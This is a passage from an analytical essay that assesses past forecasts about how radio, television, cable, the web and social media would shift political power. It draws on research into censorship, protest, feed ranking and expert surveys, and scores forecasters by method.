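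His doubts about what such movements could achieve have held up better. Vladimir Putin won the presidential election of March 2012, the Russian protests faded, and parliament sharply raised the fines for unauthorised demonstrations. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci had surveyed protesters in Cairo and found that those who used social media were more likely to have come on the first day. In *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), based partly on her time among the protesters in Istanbul's Gezi Park in 2013, she explained why early success can mislead. The organisers of the 1963 March on Washington spent months arranging transport and speakers and raising money, and in doing so built an organisation that could negotiate and change tactics. A movement that fills a square in a few days has skipped that work. When the government waits or offers talks, nobody can speak for the crowd, which tends to repeat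 the tactic that worked at first.

Tufekci's argument is based on a few movements that she knew well, so it's weaker evidence about any single cause than the VK study. But it fits what happened in Egypt and Russia, and it reconciles Shirky with Gladwell, because the easy coordination that Shirky described also lets a movement do without the discipline that Gladwell thought it needed.

### How governments responded

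The Russian government did not expect the protests of 2011 and had no time to prepare. In a later summary, *Social media and protest participation*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023) warn that their results may not apply to governments that know what to look for. Morozov had focused on those governments. His most specific forecasts are in Morozov and Myers's *The Net Delusion* (2011), the transcript of a January 2011 talk that Joanne Myers hosted at the Carnegie Council.

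Evgeny Morozov expected social media to make it much easier for governments to spy on their opponents. *The Net Delusion* quotes a KGB officer on what it once took to bug a flat. One team was stationed at each spouse's workplace and another in the building, while six people in soft shoes went in to cut the wallpaper, drill the wall and repaint the spot. This took so many people that the KGB did it only for important targets. Members of social networks publish lists of their friends themselves, so governments can collect that information with far less work.

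In the talk he predicted that face recognition would let the police match pictures of a protest to pictures that activists had posted of themselves. He expected every modern social network to have the technology within six to twelve months. That was too soon and too sweeping, but the police did come to use face recognition. In 2019 a man travelled on the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed activist. The police found images of him on the messaging service Telegram and used face recognition to trace and arrest him. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia in the case in 2023.

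Morozov also predicted that governments would replace American platforms with domestic ones, which they could pressure more easily. China had blocked Facebook and Twitter in 2009, and Russia blocked both in March 2022. For some years, though, Russia's domestic platform, VK, was harder to pressure than he expected. Activists set up VK groups for almost every city that protested in 2011, and VK's founder, Pavel Durov, refused when the security service asked him to close opposition groups.

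Morozov's forecast about censorship was less accurate. Shirky had argued that a government could not shut down its networks over a large area or for long, because a modern economy needs working phones. Morozov replied that governments would soon tailor censorship to the individual, letting investment bankers read whatever they liked while limiting anyone with 25 human rights activists among their online friends to a few approved sites. No country is known to censor mainly in this way.

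Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese websites before the censors could remove them, then checked later which had disappeared. They reported in 2013 that criticism of leaders and policies often survived, while posts about events that could bring people together in the streets usually vanished, even when they supported the government. In an experiment published the following year, they wrote their own posts, submitted them to a hundred sites at random times and on random subjects, and found the same pattern. Because the researchers decided what to post, differences between the people posting cannot explain the result.

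This is strong evidence for Shirky's view of what matters, since the Chinese state acted as if conversation worried it more than information. But it also counts against his forecast about who would win. Removing only the dangerous few per cent of posts does little of the economic damage that Shirky thought would restrain governments. Economic damage did not rule out full shutdowns either, at least in one region. India cut off communications in Kashmir in August 2019 and did not restore fast mobile internet everywhere there until February 2021.

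Morozov was right that governments would pay people to post. In 2017 King, Pan and Roberts used leaked e-mails from a Chinese local propaganda office to estimate that the state fabricated about 448 million social media posts a year. Morozov had expected paid posters to attack dissidents as foreign agents. In China they mostly avoided argument and posted cheerful messages about other things, often when discontent was rising. This is closer to his forecast that governments would distract people from politics. His least accurate statement, made in passing, was that it would be possible to mobilise all of Iran or China through Facebook within five years, although both governments were already blocking the site.

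### Populists and the vote

The evidence from Russia's protests covered one platform in one country. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2019), Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya studied how opinions changed as 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for video and social media on a phone, reached each region. They combined coverage maps with Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries between 2008 and 2017.

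Approval of the government fell on average where 3G coverage grew. The effect appeared only in countries that did not censor the internet, and it was larger where the government censored newspapers and television, presumably because people there had more to learn. After the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak about the secret offshore companies of politicians and others, people became more likely to think their government corrupt if they lived in regions with 3G. In the few countries with the least corruption, approval rose as coverage grew.

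These results seem to support the optimists, since voters who had learned something true about their rulers thought less of them. Guriev and colleagues also found that, in European elections, incumbent parties lost votes to the populist opposition as 3G spread, while other opposition parties gained nothing. Their short account of the work, FREE Policy Briefs' *Political Implications of the Rise of Mobile Broadband Internet* (2021), describes how commentators who had once praised mobile internet for helping activists came to call it a disinformation technology. The economists' data give each view some support.

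Telephone companies did not build masts at random, so regions that got 3G early may have been changing in other ways, although the study also used the fact that frequent lightning slows network construction. Because 3G brought the whole internet to phones, we cannot say how much of the effect came from social media.

The economics blog Marginal Revolution introduced the paper as ["Evidence for the Gurri thesis"](). Martin Gurri, a former media analyst at the CIA, had argued in *The Revolt of the Public* (2014) that a flood of information would destroy people's trust in governments, parties and experts by exposing their failures. He expected the resulting movements to reject things effectively but struggle to replace them. Of the forecasts here, his came closest to what happened in Europe, though he published it after the first protests and could learn from them.

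Morozov had foreseen part of this in 2009. He expected groups such as Egypt's Muslim Brotherhood to gain, because it had a large following, a skilful internet campaign and very little access to the official media. The Brotherhood won the largest share of seats in the parliamentary election after the revolution, and its candidate became president in June 2012. The army removed him a year later. Morozov's reasoning was sound, because he looked for groups that already had supporters but lacked a way to reach the public. He overestimated the Russian Movement Against Illegal Immigration, which a court banned in 2011. He was writing about authoritarian countries, so he did not forecast that outsiders would gain in established democracies.

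Shirky had expected the most dramatic effects in countries where a public sphere already restrained the government. In 2023, Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues reviewed 496 studies of digital media and democracy. They found that digital media was associated with more political participation and better access to information, often in autocracies and new democracies. Falling trust, growing populism and polarisation were more marked in established democracies. Most of the studies are correlational, so the review is better evidence of where researchers have found each pattern than of what social media caused.

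### The owners

The VK study found that protests were larger where everyone used the same network. By 2011 VK had over 90% of Russian users, enough on its own to put the Herfindahl–Hirschman index of market concentration above 8,100. This concentration made it easy for protesters to find each other, but it also meant that one company could stop them, which the debate of 2011 mostly missed. Durov chose not to stop them in 2011. In 2014 he said that the security service had demanded data on the organisers of Ukraine's protests and that he had refused. By the end of that year he had lost his post and left Russia, and a company controlled by the businessman Alisher Usmanov owned all of VK. Firms tied to the state gas company Gazprom took control in 2021, so Morozov's forecast about domestic platforms came true in Russia ten years after the 2011 debate.

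Americans used several social media platforms, but two companies owned the three most popular. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 84% of American adults said they used YouTube, 71% Facebook, 50% Instagram, 37% TikTok and 21% X, formerly Twitter. Google owns YouTube, and Meta owns Facebook and Instagram. X was one of the smaller platforms, but many politicians and journalists used it, which is probably why its owner mattered so much.

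Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, bought Twitter for about $44 billion in October 2022 and took it private. He dismissed roughly half the staff within weeks and restored accounts that the previous management had banned, including Donald Trump's. In 2024 he endorsed Trump, spent more than $250 million on the election and campaigned constantly on his own platform. None of the three writers had foreseen an owner like this. Gladwell ignored owners, and Morozov saw companies chiefly as tools that governments could use. Shirky came nearest, because he pointed out that the new public spaces were privately owned, like shopping malls, whose owners can decide which protests to allow. But he worried that companies would fail to protect speech, and didn't consider that an owner might want to help a candidate win an election.

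In *The Master Switch* (2010), Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, described how the telephone, radio and film had each started out open and come under the control of one company or a small group, and he asked whether the internet would go the same way. He was right to suspect concentration, but he didn't say which owners would use their control for politics. That would have been hard to know in 2010, when Elon Musk was best known for cars and rockets.

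Ranking, the software that chooses which posts each user sees first, is a less visible form of influence than an owner's own posts. Several research teams have tested how it affects political views. The largest early test took place on Facebook and Instagram during the American election of 2020. For three months, Andrew Guess and colleagues showed some users posts in chronological order instead of the usual ranking. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes hardly changed. Meta supplied the data and the access but did not have the final say over what the academics published.

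Two experiments on X found larger effects. In one, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension, which required no permission from the company, to reorder the feeds of 1,256 volunteers during the 2024 campaign. After ten days, volunteers who saw fewer posts hostile to democracy or to the other party felt warmer towards that party, and those who saw more felt colder. Each change was about two points on a 100-point scale. That is small, but the experiment was short, and nobody knows whether the effect would grow or fade over years.

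In the other experiment, published in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues paid about 5,000 American users of X in 2023 to spend seven weeks with either the ranked feed or a chronological one. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one shifted towards conservative positions on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Trump and the war in Ukraine, though they did not change party. People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not shift away from those positions. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off.

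This probably helps explain why the test on Facebook found so little. Turning off a ranking doesn't measure any effect that persists afterward, and those users had spent years building their lists of friends and pages under the ranking. The two platforms also differ in other ways, and Facebook's ranking may have had less of a political lean.

The X experiment does not show that Musk designed the ranking to help conservatives. In 2021, a year before he bought the company, Twitter's researchers reported that its ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries they studied, but they could not explain why. A ranking built only to hold people's attention might favour one side by accident, and it is very hard for outsiders to tell whether a bias arose that way or because the owner ordered it.

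In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to give up the American service or face a ban, partly because it feared that Beijing could influence what users saw. In January 2026 a joint venture led by American investors, including the software company Oracle, took over the service. Morozov had forecast that states would insist on domestic platforms because these were easier to influence, but he was thinking of Russia, China and Iran rather than the United States.

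## What surveyed experts expected of the internet, 2004 to 2020

Barlow, Shirky and most others who forecast the effects of the web and social media did so in essays or talks, so anyone checking their forecasts has to work out what they meant and by when. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and Elon University ran surveys that avoid part of this problem. From 2004 they showed hundreds of experts written statements about the internet's future, most of them with a date, and asked them whether they agreed. They had run twelve surveys by the end of 2020. In *Predicting the Internet*, Vogels, Rainie and Anderson (2020) checked eight of the statements.

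### Who answered, and what they saw

The surveys grew out of Pool's study of the telephone. In 2001 Lee Rainie, who directed Pew's internet research, suggested that Elon repeat Pool's work for the internet. Two years later Janna Quitney Anderson's class at Elon began a database that eventually held more than 4,000 predictions from 1990 to 1995, a much larger collection than Book and Frontani's. Pew and Elon then tracked down many of the forecasters and asked them about the next decade. Pew Research Center (2006) explained that people who had been so thoughtful in the early 1990s should be just as insightful now. But the team invited forecasters without regard to whether their predictions had come true.

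For the first survey, reported in *The Future of the Internet* (Fox, Anderson and Rainie, 2005), Pew e-mailed just under 1,000 people in the autumn of 2004 and asked them to pass the invitation on to friends and colleagues. About 7% of the addresses did not work, so at least a quarter of the 1,286 respondents must have received the invitation from someone other than Pew. About half of all respondents had been online before 1993. Roughly a third worked at universities and another third for companies. Vinton Cerf and Esther Dyson, whose forecasts from the 1990s proved fairly accurate, both took part.

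These respondents read fourteen statements about the next ten years. They could agree, disagree or challenge the wording, and then comment. Between 15% and 20% skipped each statement.

By the survey of December 2009 and January 2010, the format had changed, and each question asked respondents to pick the likelier of two opposite statements about 2020. Of the 895 who answered, 371 were longtime participants, and the rest came through other experts, Pew's mailing list, Twitter or Facebook. In *The Future of the Internet*, Anderson and Rainie (2010) warned that they cared more about the written comments than the votes. Many respondents picked one statement and then wrote that both were partly likely, or that they would have preferred an outcome that wasn't offered.

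### Why 72% agreement is not a 72% chance

In that survey's best-known result, 72% of respondents expected online cooperation to make governments, businesses and other institutions "significantly more efficient and responsive" by 2020. The figure doesn't measure how strongly respondents leaned toward that view, so it is not the same as a 72% chance.

The surveys can't test calibration because they report the share of experts who think an outcome is the likelier one, not the probability each expert gives it. If a hundred experts all think an event has a 60% chance of happening, the survey will report 100% agreement. If 72 are certain that it will happen and 28 are certain that it won't, the survey will report 72%.

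The votes don't represent experts in general either, because people chose whether to take part. Pew gave no margin of error for that reason. Some respondents did not vote for what they expected. Many who picked the statement that the internet would stay open added that this was a "hope".

### Eight statements whose date has passed

The table covers eight statements about who would gain or lose power. The statements about 2014 come from the first survey, those about 2020 from the 2009–10 and 2011 surveys, and the last from the 2014 survey.

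| Statement, shortened | Vote | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| By 2014 governments will make more arrests through surveillance by networked devices | 59% agreed, 15% disagreed | Probably right |
| By 2014 the internet will substantially increase civic involvement | 42% agreed, 29% disagreed | Wrong |
| By 2014 most people will filter out opposing views online, which will polarise politics further | 32% agreed, 37% disagreed | Half right |
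| By 2014 more than half of American votes will be cast online, and turnout will rise | 32% agreed, 35% disagreed | Wrong |
| By 2020 online cooperation will make institutions significantly more efficient and responsive | 72%, against 26% for the opposite | Doubtful |
| By 2020 most disputes over the flow of information online will end with few restrictions | 61%, against 33% | Wrong |
| By 2020 Western technology firms that help authoritarian governments block protesters will face significant penalties elsewhere | 51%, against 39% | Wrong |
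| By 2025 sharing content online will not have become significantly harder | 65%, against 35% | Wrong in many countries |

**Surveillance.** In 2011 American mobile phone companies answered about 1.3 million requests from law enforcement for customers' data, so phones had become a routine source of evidence, but nobody counts the arrests that followed. One respondent complained that the prediction of more arrests could hardly fail, because a growing population means more arrests anyway. Susan Crawford, a law professor, agreed that surveillance would grow but expected private firms to use their data for marketing and keep it from the government. She was right about the marketing, but Snowden's leaks showed that the government was also getting a great deal of the firms' data.

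**Civic involvement.** According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 28.8% of Americans volunteered for an organisation in the year to September 2004 and 25.3% in the year to September 2014. Volunteering is narrower than the group membership that the statement described, but a substantial rise in involvement should have raised the volunteering rate too. Mark Rovner, an online fundraiser, wrote that the new memberships might be "loose and ephemeral" and gave Howard Dean's presidential campaign as an example. Tufekci made a similar argument about protest movements thirteen years later.

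**Filtering and polarisation.** This statement predicted both, but only polarisation came true. A Pew survey in 2014 found that the share of Americans with consistently liberal or consistently conservative opinions had doubled in twenty years, from 10% to 21%. But Facebook's own researchers reported in 2015 that more than a quarter of the political and other serious news in users' feeds cut across ideological lines, so most people were not shutting out the other side. A respondent who expected polarisation but not filtering had no good way to vote. Jorge Reina Schement of Penn State University gave the most sensible answer, commenting that polarisation came from conflicting values and that the internet would only contribute to it.

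Half the respondents disagreed with or challenged the statement about online voting. Very few Americans voted online in 2014, and turnout that year was about 36%, the lowest in a midterm election since 1942. Several sceptics wrote that nobody could make an online voting system secure, and one pointed out that there was no reliable way to prevent coercion without a private voting booth. The question was as much about computer security as politics, and many of the respondents knew computer security well.

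**Responsive institutions.** In Pew's polls, 22% of Americans in 2010 and 20% in 2020 trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time. Trust is an imperfect measure of responsiveness, because someone can renew a passport more quickly and still distrust Congress. Vogels and colleagues report that government responsiveness had risen in most countries by 2019, while most Americans doubted that their elected officials responded to them. The statement covered businesses and charities as well as governments, so no single measure can show whether it was right.

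The comments were more cautious than the vote. Respondents in *The Impact of the Internet on Institutions in the Future* (Anderson and Rainie, 2010) broadly agreed that businesses would change much faster than public agencies. Michael Nelson, a former White House technology adviser, explained that he banked with Wells Fargo by choice but had to deal with the motor vehicle department because he owned a car, so the department had less reason to improve. Sandra Kelly, a marketing specialist at 3M, predicted that third parties would start on the internet and gain votes rapidly, perhaps at the next election. Her prediction, like the videotex study of 1982, did not account for the electoral rules.

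**An open internet.** Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights worldwide, found that global internet freedom declined every year in the decade to 2020. The campaign group Access Now counted 213 deliberate internet shutdowns in 33 countries in 2019. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission voted to repeal the rules that made internet providers treat all traffic alike.

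Pew Research Center's *Future of the Internet IV* reprints respondents' reasons. Jerry Berman, who chaired a group that campaigned for civil liberties online, trusted users to band together and keep the network open. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, expected governments to gain only a little control. Among those who disagreed, the writer Howard Rheingold pointed to recent events in China and Iran, and Crawford now thought that "the locked-down future is more realistic".

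David Clark of MIT, who had helped design the internet, thought the survey question missed the point. He expected people to hand over more of their online activity to professionally run services, and thought the important issue was whether they could still choose whom to trust. His answer describes the 2010s better than either of the survey's two statements. The network still carried almost any kind of data, but a few large platforms decided much of what people saw on it.

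**Technology firms and protesters.** In October 2019 Apple removed an app that Hong Kong protesters were using to track the police, after Chinese state media had criticised it. Apple said people had used the app to target officers. The company faced no significant penalty in other markets. The optimists were partly right, because public pressure sometimes worked. In 2020 the network equipment company Sandvine cancelled a contract in Belarus after reports that the government had used its technology to block websites during an election.

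This statement comes from the 2011 survey of 1,021 people. Pew Research Center (2012) reports that 39% chose the opposite statement, while the retrospective gives 34%. The opposite statement also went too far, since it predicted that Western firms would earn significant income by censoring for authoritarian governments. Stowe Boyd, a consultant, came closer than either statement by forecasting a fragmented web in which different principles would govern different regions.

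More than 1,400 experts answered a question about sharing content online by 2025, according to the news site Latin Post (2014). In 2025 Freedom House reported that internet freedom had declined for the fifteenth consecutive year. By then Russia had blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter. Americans noticed much less change, but the question was about internet users worldwide.

### Scoring the votes

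Any score for the 72% vote is weak evidence of accuracy, because it depends mostly on the checker's judgement. If we treat the share as a probability and decide that institutions did not become significantly more responsive, the Brier score is 0.72 × 0.72 = 0.52, about twice as bad as the 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. If we decide that they did, the score is 0.28 × 0.28 = 0.08, which is very good. The evidence does not clearly favour either reading.

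The first survey is also harder to score because many people skipped or challenged statements. About 32% of all respondents agreed with the statement on online voting, which gives a score of 0.32 × 0.32 = 0.10. Counting only those who agreed or disagreed raises the share to 48% (32 out of 67) and the score to 0.23.

Six of the eight statements were fairly clearly right or wrong. Using the share of all respondents, their average score is 0.25, no better than always saying 50%. Adding the statement on institutions as a failure raises the average to 0.29, and adding it as a success lowers it to 0.23. These scores give no reason to think that a majority of such experts predicts who will gain power better than a coin toss. The respondents may still have had some foresight, since some of their comments were very good and eight statements are a small sample.

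Respondents seem to have agreed more about technology than about its consequences. According to Elon University's *Experts and analysts assess the future of the internet* (2008), they expected phones to become a primary way of going online and voice recognition to improve. In 2014 Anderson told PBS it was striking that the experts agreed on what would change but gave such varied answers about the effects on users.

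### From hope to alarm

In the summer of 2019, Pew Research Center and Elon asked more than 10,000 people how technology would affect democracy between then and 2030, and 979 answered. Pew's *Many Tech Experts Say Digital Disruption Will Hurt Democracy* reports that 49% expected technology to mostly weaken democracy, 33% expected it to mostly strengthen democracy, and 18% expected little change. Ten years earlier, 72% had been hopeful about institutions.

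The change is real but smaller than those two figures suggest, partly because the wording differed and the later survey offered three choices instead of two. Even in the earlier surveys, respondents were hopeful mainly about institutions and the openness of the network. In 2004 most expected more surveillance, and in the 2007–08 survey 56% rejected the idea that the internet would make people more tolerant by 2020.

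The experts' alarm followed major political events. The 2014 survey came a year after Snowden's leaks, and Anderson said it was the first in which most respondents described as many potential negatives as positives. The 2019 survey came three years after the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's first election as president, and Pew itself presented the worry about democracy as a product of those years. Yet Freedom House had recorded more countries losing freedom than gaining it in every year since 2006, so the decline was already four years old when 72% of respondents expected more responsive institutions. Its causes went well beyond the internet, but the data were available to anyone forecasting the future of governments.

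Some respondents acknowledged that earlier forecasts had been too optimistic. Brad Templeton, a former head of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wrote that "past analysis underestimated the threats". Marc Rotenberg, a privacy campaigner, called the old belief that technology would strengthen democratic institutions naive. Still, 84% of respondents to the same survey expected significant social and civic innovation by 2030, according to Pew Research Center's *Experts Predict More Digital Innovation by 2030 Aimed at Enhancing Democracy* (2020).

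### How the authors checked their own surveys

Vogels and colleagues compared each of their eight statements with later evidence but gave no scores. For most topics they interviewed someone whose forecast had held up well, so the interviews provide little evidence about the hundreds who were wrong.

Their retrospective also shows that a statement making several claims is hard to judge. In 2005–06, 56% of respondents agreed that by 2020 mobile communications would be available to anyone anywhere "at an extremely low cost". By 2020 about 93% of the world's population lived within reach of a 3G network or better, so the availability claim was nearly right. But a gigabyte of data cost an average of $75.20 in Zimbabwe and $0.88 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

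The most useful interview was with Jamais Cascio of the Institute for the Future, who had argued in 2009 that the internet would make people smarter. He said he had entirely missed its effect on emotion. He also said that he and others had assumed it was always good for marginalised groups to find one another, and had forgotten that some groups are marginal because they do harm.

Respondents faced no penalty for such mistakes. They could answer anonymously, and the organisers kept inviting people from earlier surveys regardless of their record. In 2010 Stephen Downes, a Canadian education researcher, wrote that by 2020 the world would be well into replacing its industrial-age institutions with information-age ones. Asked about it in November 2020, he said the change would need another ten years.

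## Which forecasters and which methods did better

The table covers forty forecasts, from radio to social media, that each named a group that would gain power and gave a reason. Some forecasters argued from a technology's features, such as its reach into every home. Others extrapolated from how its first listeners, candidates or bloggers used it. "Ownership" covers arguments from who would own or control a channel, what those people wanted and what the channel would cost. "Analogy" means a comparison with an earlier medium or movement.

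The type "writer" includes journalists. The verdicts concern who gained, so a forecaster can be rated right and still have got details wrong. "Partly right" usually means that the expected winners gained less than the forecaster claimed, or that only some of them gained.

| Medium | Forecaster | Type | Method | Expected winner | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US radio | The Nation, 1922 | Writer | Ownership | Station owners | Partly right |
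| US radio | Radio Broadcast, 1922 | Writer | Features | Listeners | Wrong |
| US radio | Helen Bullitt Lowry, 1924 | Writer | Early use | The public, over party bosses | Too vague |
| US radio | Robert La Follette, 1924 | Politician | Features | Candidates with a hostile press | Wrong |
| US radio | Luther Johnson, 1926 | Politician | Ownership | Station owners | Partly right |
| US radio | Earl Reeves, 1928 | Writer | Features | Voters, and candidates over parties | Partly right |
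| US radio | James Harbord, 1929 | Executive | Features | Listeners | Wrong |
| US radio | Jack Woodford, 1929 | Writer | Early use | Advertisers | Partly right |
| German radio | Hans Bredow, before 1933 | Official | Ownership | Democratic governments | Wrong |
| German radio | Eugen Hadamovsky, 1933 | Official | Ownership | Whoever chose the programmes | Right |
| Television | Bernard Smith, 1940s | Writer | Ownership | The few who could afford a station | Right |
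| Television | Russell Baker, 1955 | Writer | Early use | Sitting members of Congress | Right |
| Television | Edward R. Murrow, 1958 | Writer | Ownership | Sponsors, at viewers' expense | Partly right |
| Television | John F. Kennedy, 1959 | Politician | Early use | Candidates with a congenial manner | Partly right |
| Television | Sig Mickelson and Frank Stanton, 1960–62 | Executive | Features | Voters | Wrong |
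| Television | Nicholas Johnson, 1968 | Official | Ownership | Media owners | Partly right |
| Cable | Eugene Rostow's task force, 1968 | Official | Features | Minorities | Wrong |
| Cable | Ralph Lee Smith, 1970 | Writer | Ownership | Cable operators, unless regulators acted | Right |
| Cable | Amitai Etzioni, about 1972 | Scholar | Features | Citizens in electronic town meetings | Wrong |
| Cable | Ross Feldberg, 1974 | Activist | Ownership | Cable operators and the government | Partly right |
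| Cable | Institute for the Future, 1982 | Scholar | Features | Voters and small parties | Wrong |
| Cable | Russell Neuman, 1991 | Scholar | Ownership | National media companies | Partly right |
| Web | George Gilder, 1990 | Writer | Features | Individuals | Wrong beneficiary |
| Web | Michael Dertouzos, 1992 | Engineer | Early use | Citizens, over authoritarian governments | Wrong |
| Web | Mitch Kapor, 1993 | Activist | Ownership | Existing large companies | Wrong beneficiary |
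| Web | John Perry Barlow, 1994 | Activist | Ownership | The American government | Right |
| Web | Esther Dyson, 1995 | Executive | Ownership | Companies that could give content away | Right |
| Web | Daniel Max, 1995 | Writer | Features | Ordinary people who publish | Partly right |
| Web | Todd Lappin, 1995 | Writer | Analogy | Mass marketers | Partly right |
| Web | John Perry Barlow, 1996 | Activist | Features | Users, over governments | Wrong |
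| Web | Herbert Schiller, 1990s | Scholar | Ownership | Existing large companies | Wrong beneficiary |
| Web | Eszter Hargittai, 1998 | Scholar | Analogy | Companies that sort websites | Partly right |
| Web | Lawrence Lessig, 1999 | Scholar | Ownership | Governments and businesses | Right |
| Web | Rupert Murdoch, 2006 | Executive | Early use | Bloggers and other users | Wrong beneficiary |
| Web | Yochai Benkler, 2006 | Scholar | Early use | Volunteers and small publishers | Partly right |
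| Social media | Clay Shirky, 2008–11 | Scholar | Early use | Protesters | Partly right |
| Social media | Evgeny Morozov, 2009–11 | Activist | Ownership | Governments, and extremists | Right |
| Social media | Malcolm Gladwell, 2010 | Writer | Analogy | Those already in power | Partly right |
| Social media | Tim Wu, 2010 | Scholar | Analogy | One company or a few | Right |
| Social media | Martin Gurri, 2014 | Writer | Early use | Outsiders, over institutions | Right |

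Ten forecasts were right and fifteen partly right. Ten were wrong, four named the wrong beneficiary and one was too vague to check.

The forecaster's profession made little visible difference. Writers were right four times out of fourteen, scholars twice out of nine, activists twice out of five, executives once out of four, and politicians and officials once out of seven. The only engineer was wrong, but engineers mostly forecast what machines would do or how many people would buy them. Three of the four executive forecasts came from people whose companies stood to gain if the public believed the forecasts.

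The methods differed much more.

| Method | Right | Partly right | Wrong beneficiary | Wrong | Too vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Analogy | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Early use | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Features | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 0 |

Counting a partly right forecast as half, forecasts based on ownership and on analogy each score 63%, those based on early use 44%, and those based on features 9%. John Perry Barlow made two forecasts about the same medium, and he was right when he reasoned from ownership and wrong when he reasoned from features. This is the closest example here to a controlled comparison, but it is only one pair.

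The forty forecasts are a small sample and far from a random one. They survive because somebody thought them worth reprinting, many of the forecasters read and repeated one another, and all forty concern just six cases. Some of the labels are also debatable. Morozov argued partly from how the police in Minsk had used a blogging site, and if his forecast were relabelled "early use", the figure for ownership would drop to 60%. A stricter judge could shift many verdicts by one step, but the features method probably failed too often for that to matter.

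### Did the critics of owners reason better?

All sixteen ownership forecasts predicted that an owner, a company or a government would gain, although Morozov also named extremists. All eleven features forecasts predicted gains for listeners, voters, users or some other group that didn't control the channel. Comparing the two methods therefore also compares pessimists with optimists, and the counts cannot show whether method or outlook explains any difference in accuracy.

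A forecaster who knew nothing about technology would have been right six times by always predicting that a few companies or the state would end up in control. Two networks dominated American radio, the government took over German radio, three networks dominated television, and most cable subscribers had only one operator available. Google came to dominate search, and two companies own the three most popular social platforms in America. Critics who always made the same prediction may have had excellent reasons for it, but their accuracy doesn't prove that they did.

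We could detect a habit of always predicting concentrated control only if control of some medium had spread out and stayed that way, and that happened with none of the six. The early telephone came closest, because anyone who forecast in 1893 that Bell would keep the whole business was wrong for more than a decade. The three television networks did dominate, but they lost their hold on the evening audience within about thirty years, so a critic who expected them to keep it was right about the 1970s and wrong about the 2000s.

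The ownership forecasters' specific claims are more informative than their general point that the strong would gain, and their record on those claims is ordinary. Luther Johnson overestimated the owners' hold on elections, Kapor and Schiller expected the wrong companies to win, and Neuman expected too little change in what people watched. Bredow wrongly assumed that the people in charge of German radio would stay in charge.

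Dyson, Barlow (in 1994) and, mostly, Lessig did better on the details. All three began with a motive somebody already had and technology already in use or close to it. Feldberg also understood the owners' motives, but he feared surveillance through a service that almost nobody bought. This agrees with Pool's finding about combining technical and market analysis. Knowing who owns a channel helps a great deal if the forecaster also asks whether anyone will pay for it.

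### How often long lists of predictions come true

Several researchers have graded much longer lists of predictions, mostly about technology. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions about new technology and its effects with the outcomes. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the specific field was unrelated to it. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

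Accuracy varied widely by field. *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, a chapter of a textbook on technology forecasting, reports that Wise sorted the predictions into eighteen areas. Forecasters were right in 18% of 22 predictions about housing technology and 78% of 18 predictions about new materials, and the median accuracy across areas was 45%. The chapter calls this much better than chance, but that is hard to justify because nobody knows how often a guess would succeed when forecasters choose how bold to be.

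In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had turned to forecasting, and Anthony Wiener published a list of a hundred innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Albright found 80% of their forecasts about computers and communication correct. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016) describes the grading. Eight judges with scientific and industrial backgrounds rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and a forecast passed if its average was 2 or lower. About 45% of the hundred passed. Cheap high-capacity communication for homes and businesses received one of the best ratings, and human hibernation one of the worst.

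Albright divided the list into nine fields, one of which was computers and communication, and explained that the steady trends in that field sustained themselves because cheaper equipment let more people experiment with it.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. The phrase is ambiguous, but they also printed a second list of "less likely" innovations, to which they gave odds between one to five and five to one. Five to one is a probability of 83%, so Muehlhauser infers that they must have given the hundred innovations on the first list a higher probability than that. If they gave each one a 92.5% chance and 45% happened, their Brier score was 0.45 × 0.075² + 0.55 × 0.925² = 0.47, far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%.

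Science fiction writers are a different sort of sample, because they became famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, asked Arb Research to grade the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because he wanted to know whether long-range forecasts about advanced AI deserved attention. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky (2022) reports that Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and sorted the predictions by whether they concerned what technology could do or how it would interact with the economy and culture.

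Karnofsky gives totals for all predictions and for technology alone, so subtracting the second from the first shows how the rest did. The table covers predictions made at least thirty years ahead, except those Arb found ambiguous.

| Author | Right about technology | Right about its interaction with the economy and culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
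| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| All three | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

Each of the three was less accurate about society than about machines, and Wise found the same pattern for an earlier period. Clarke made well over half of the predictions, so the totals mostly reflect his record. Most of the predictions had no clear date, and Arb filled in an average one. The grades are also open to dispute. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than fifty years, and a man orbited the earth twelve years later. One reader objected in the comments under Karnofsky's essay that Arb had marked this prediction wrong.

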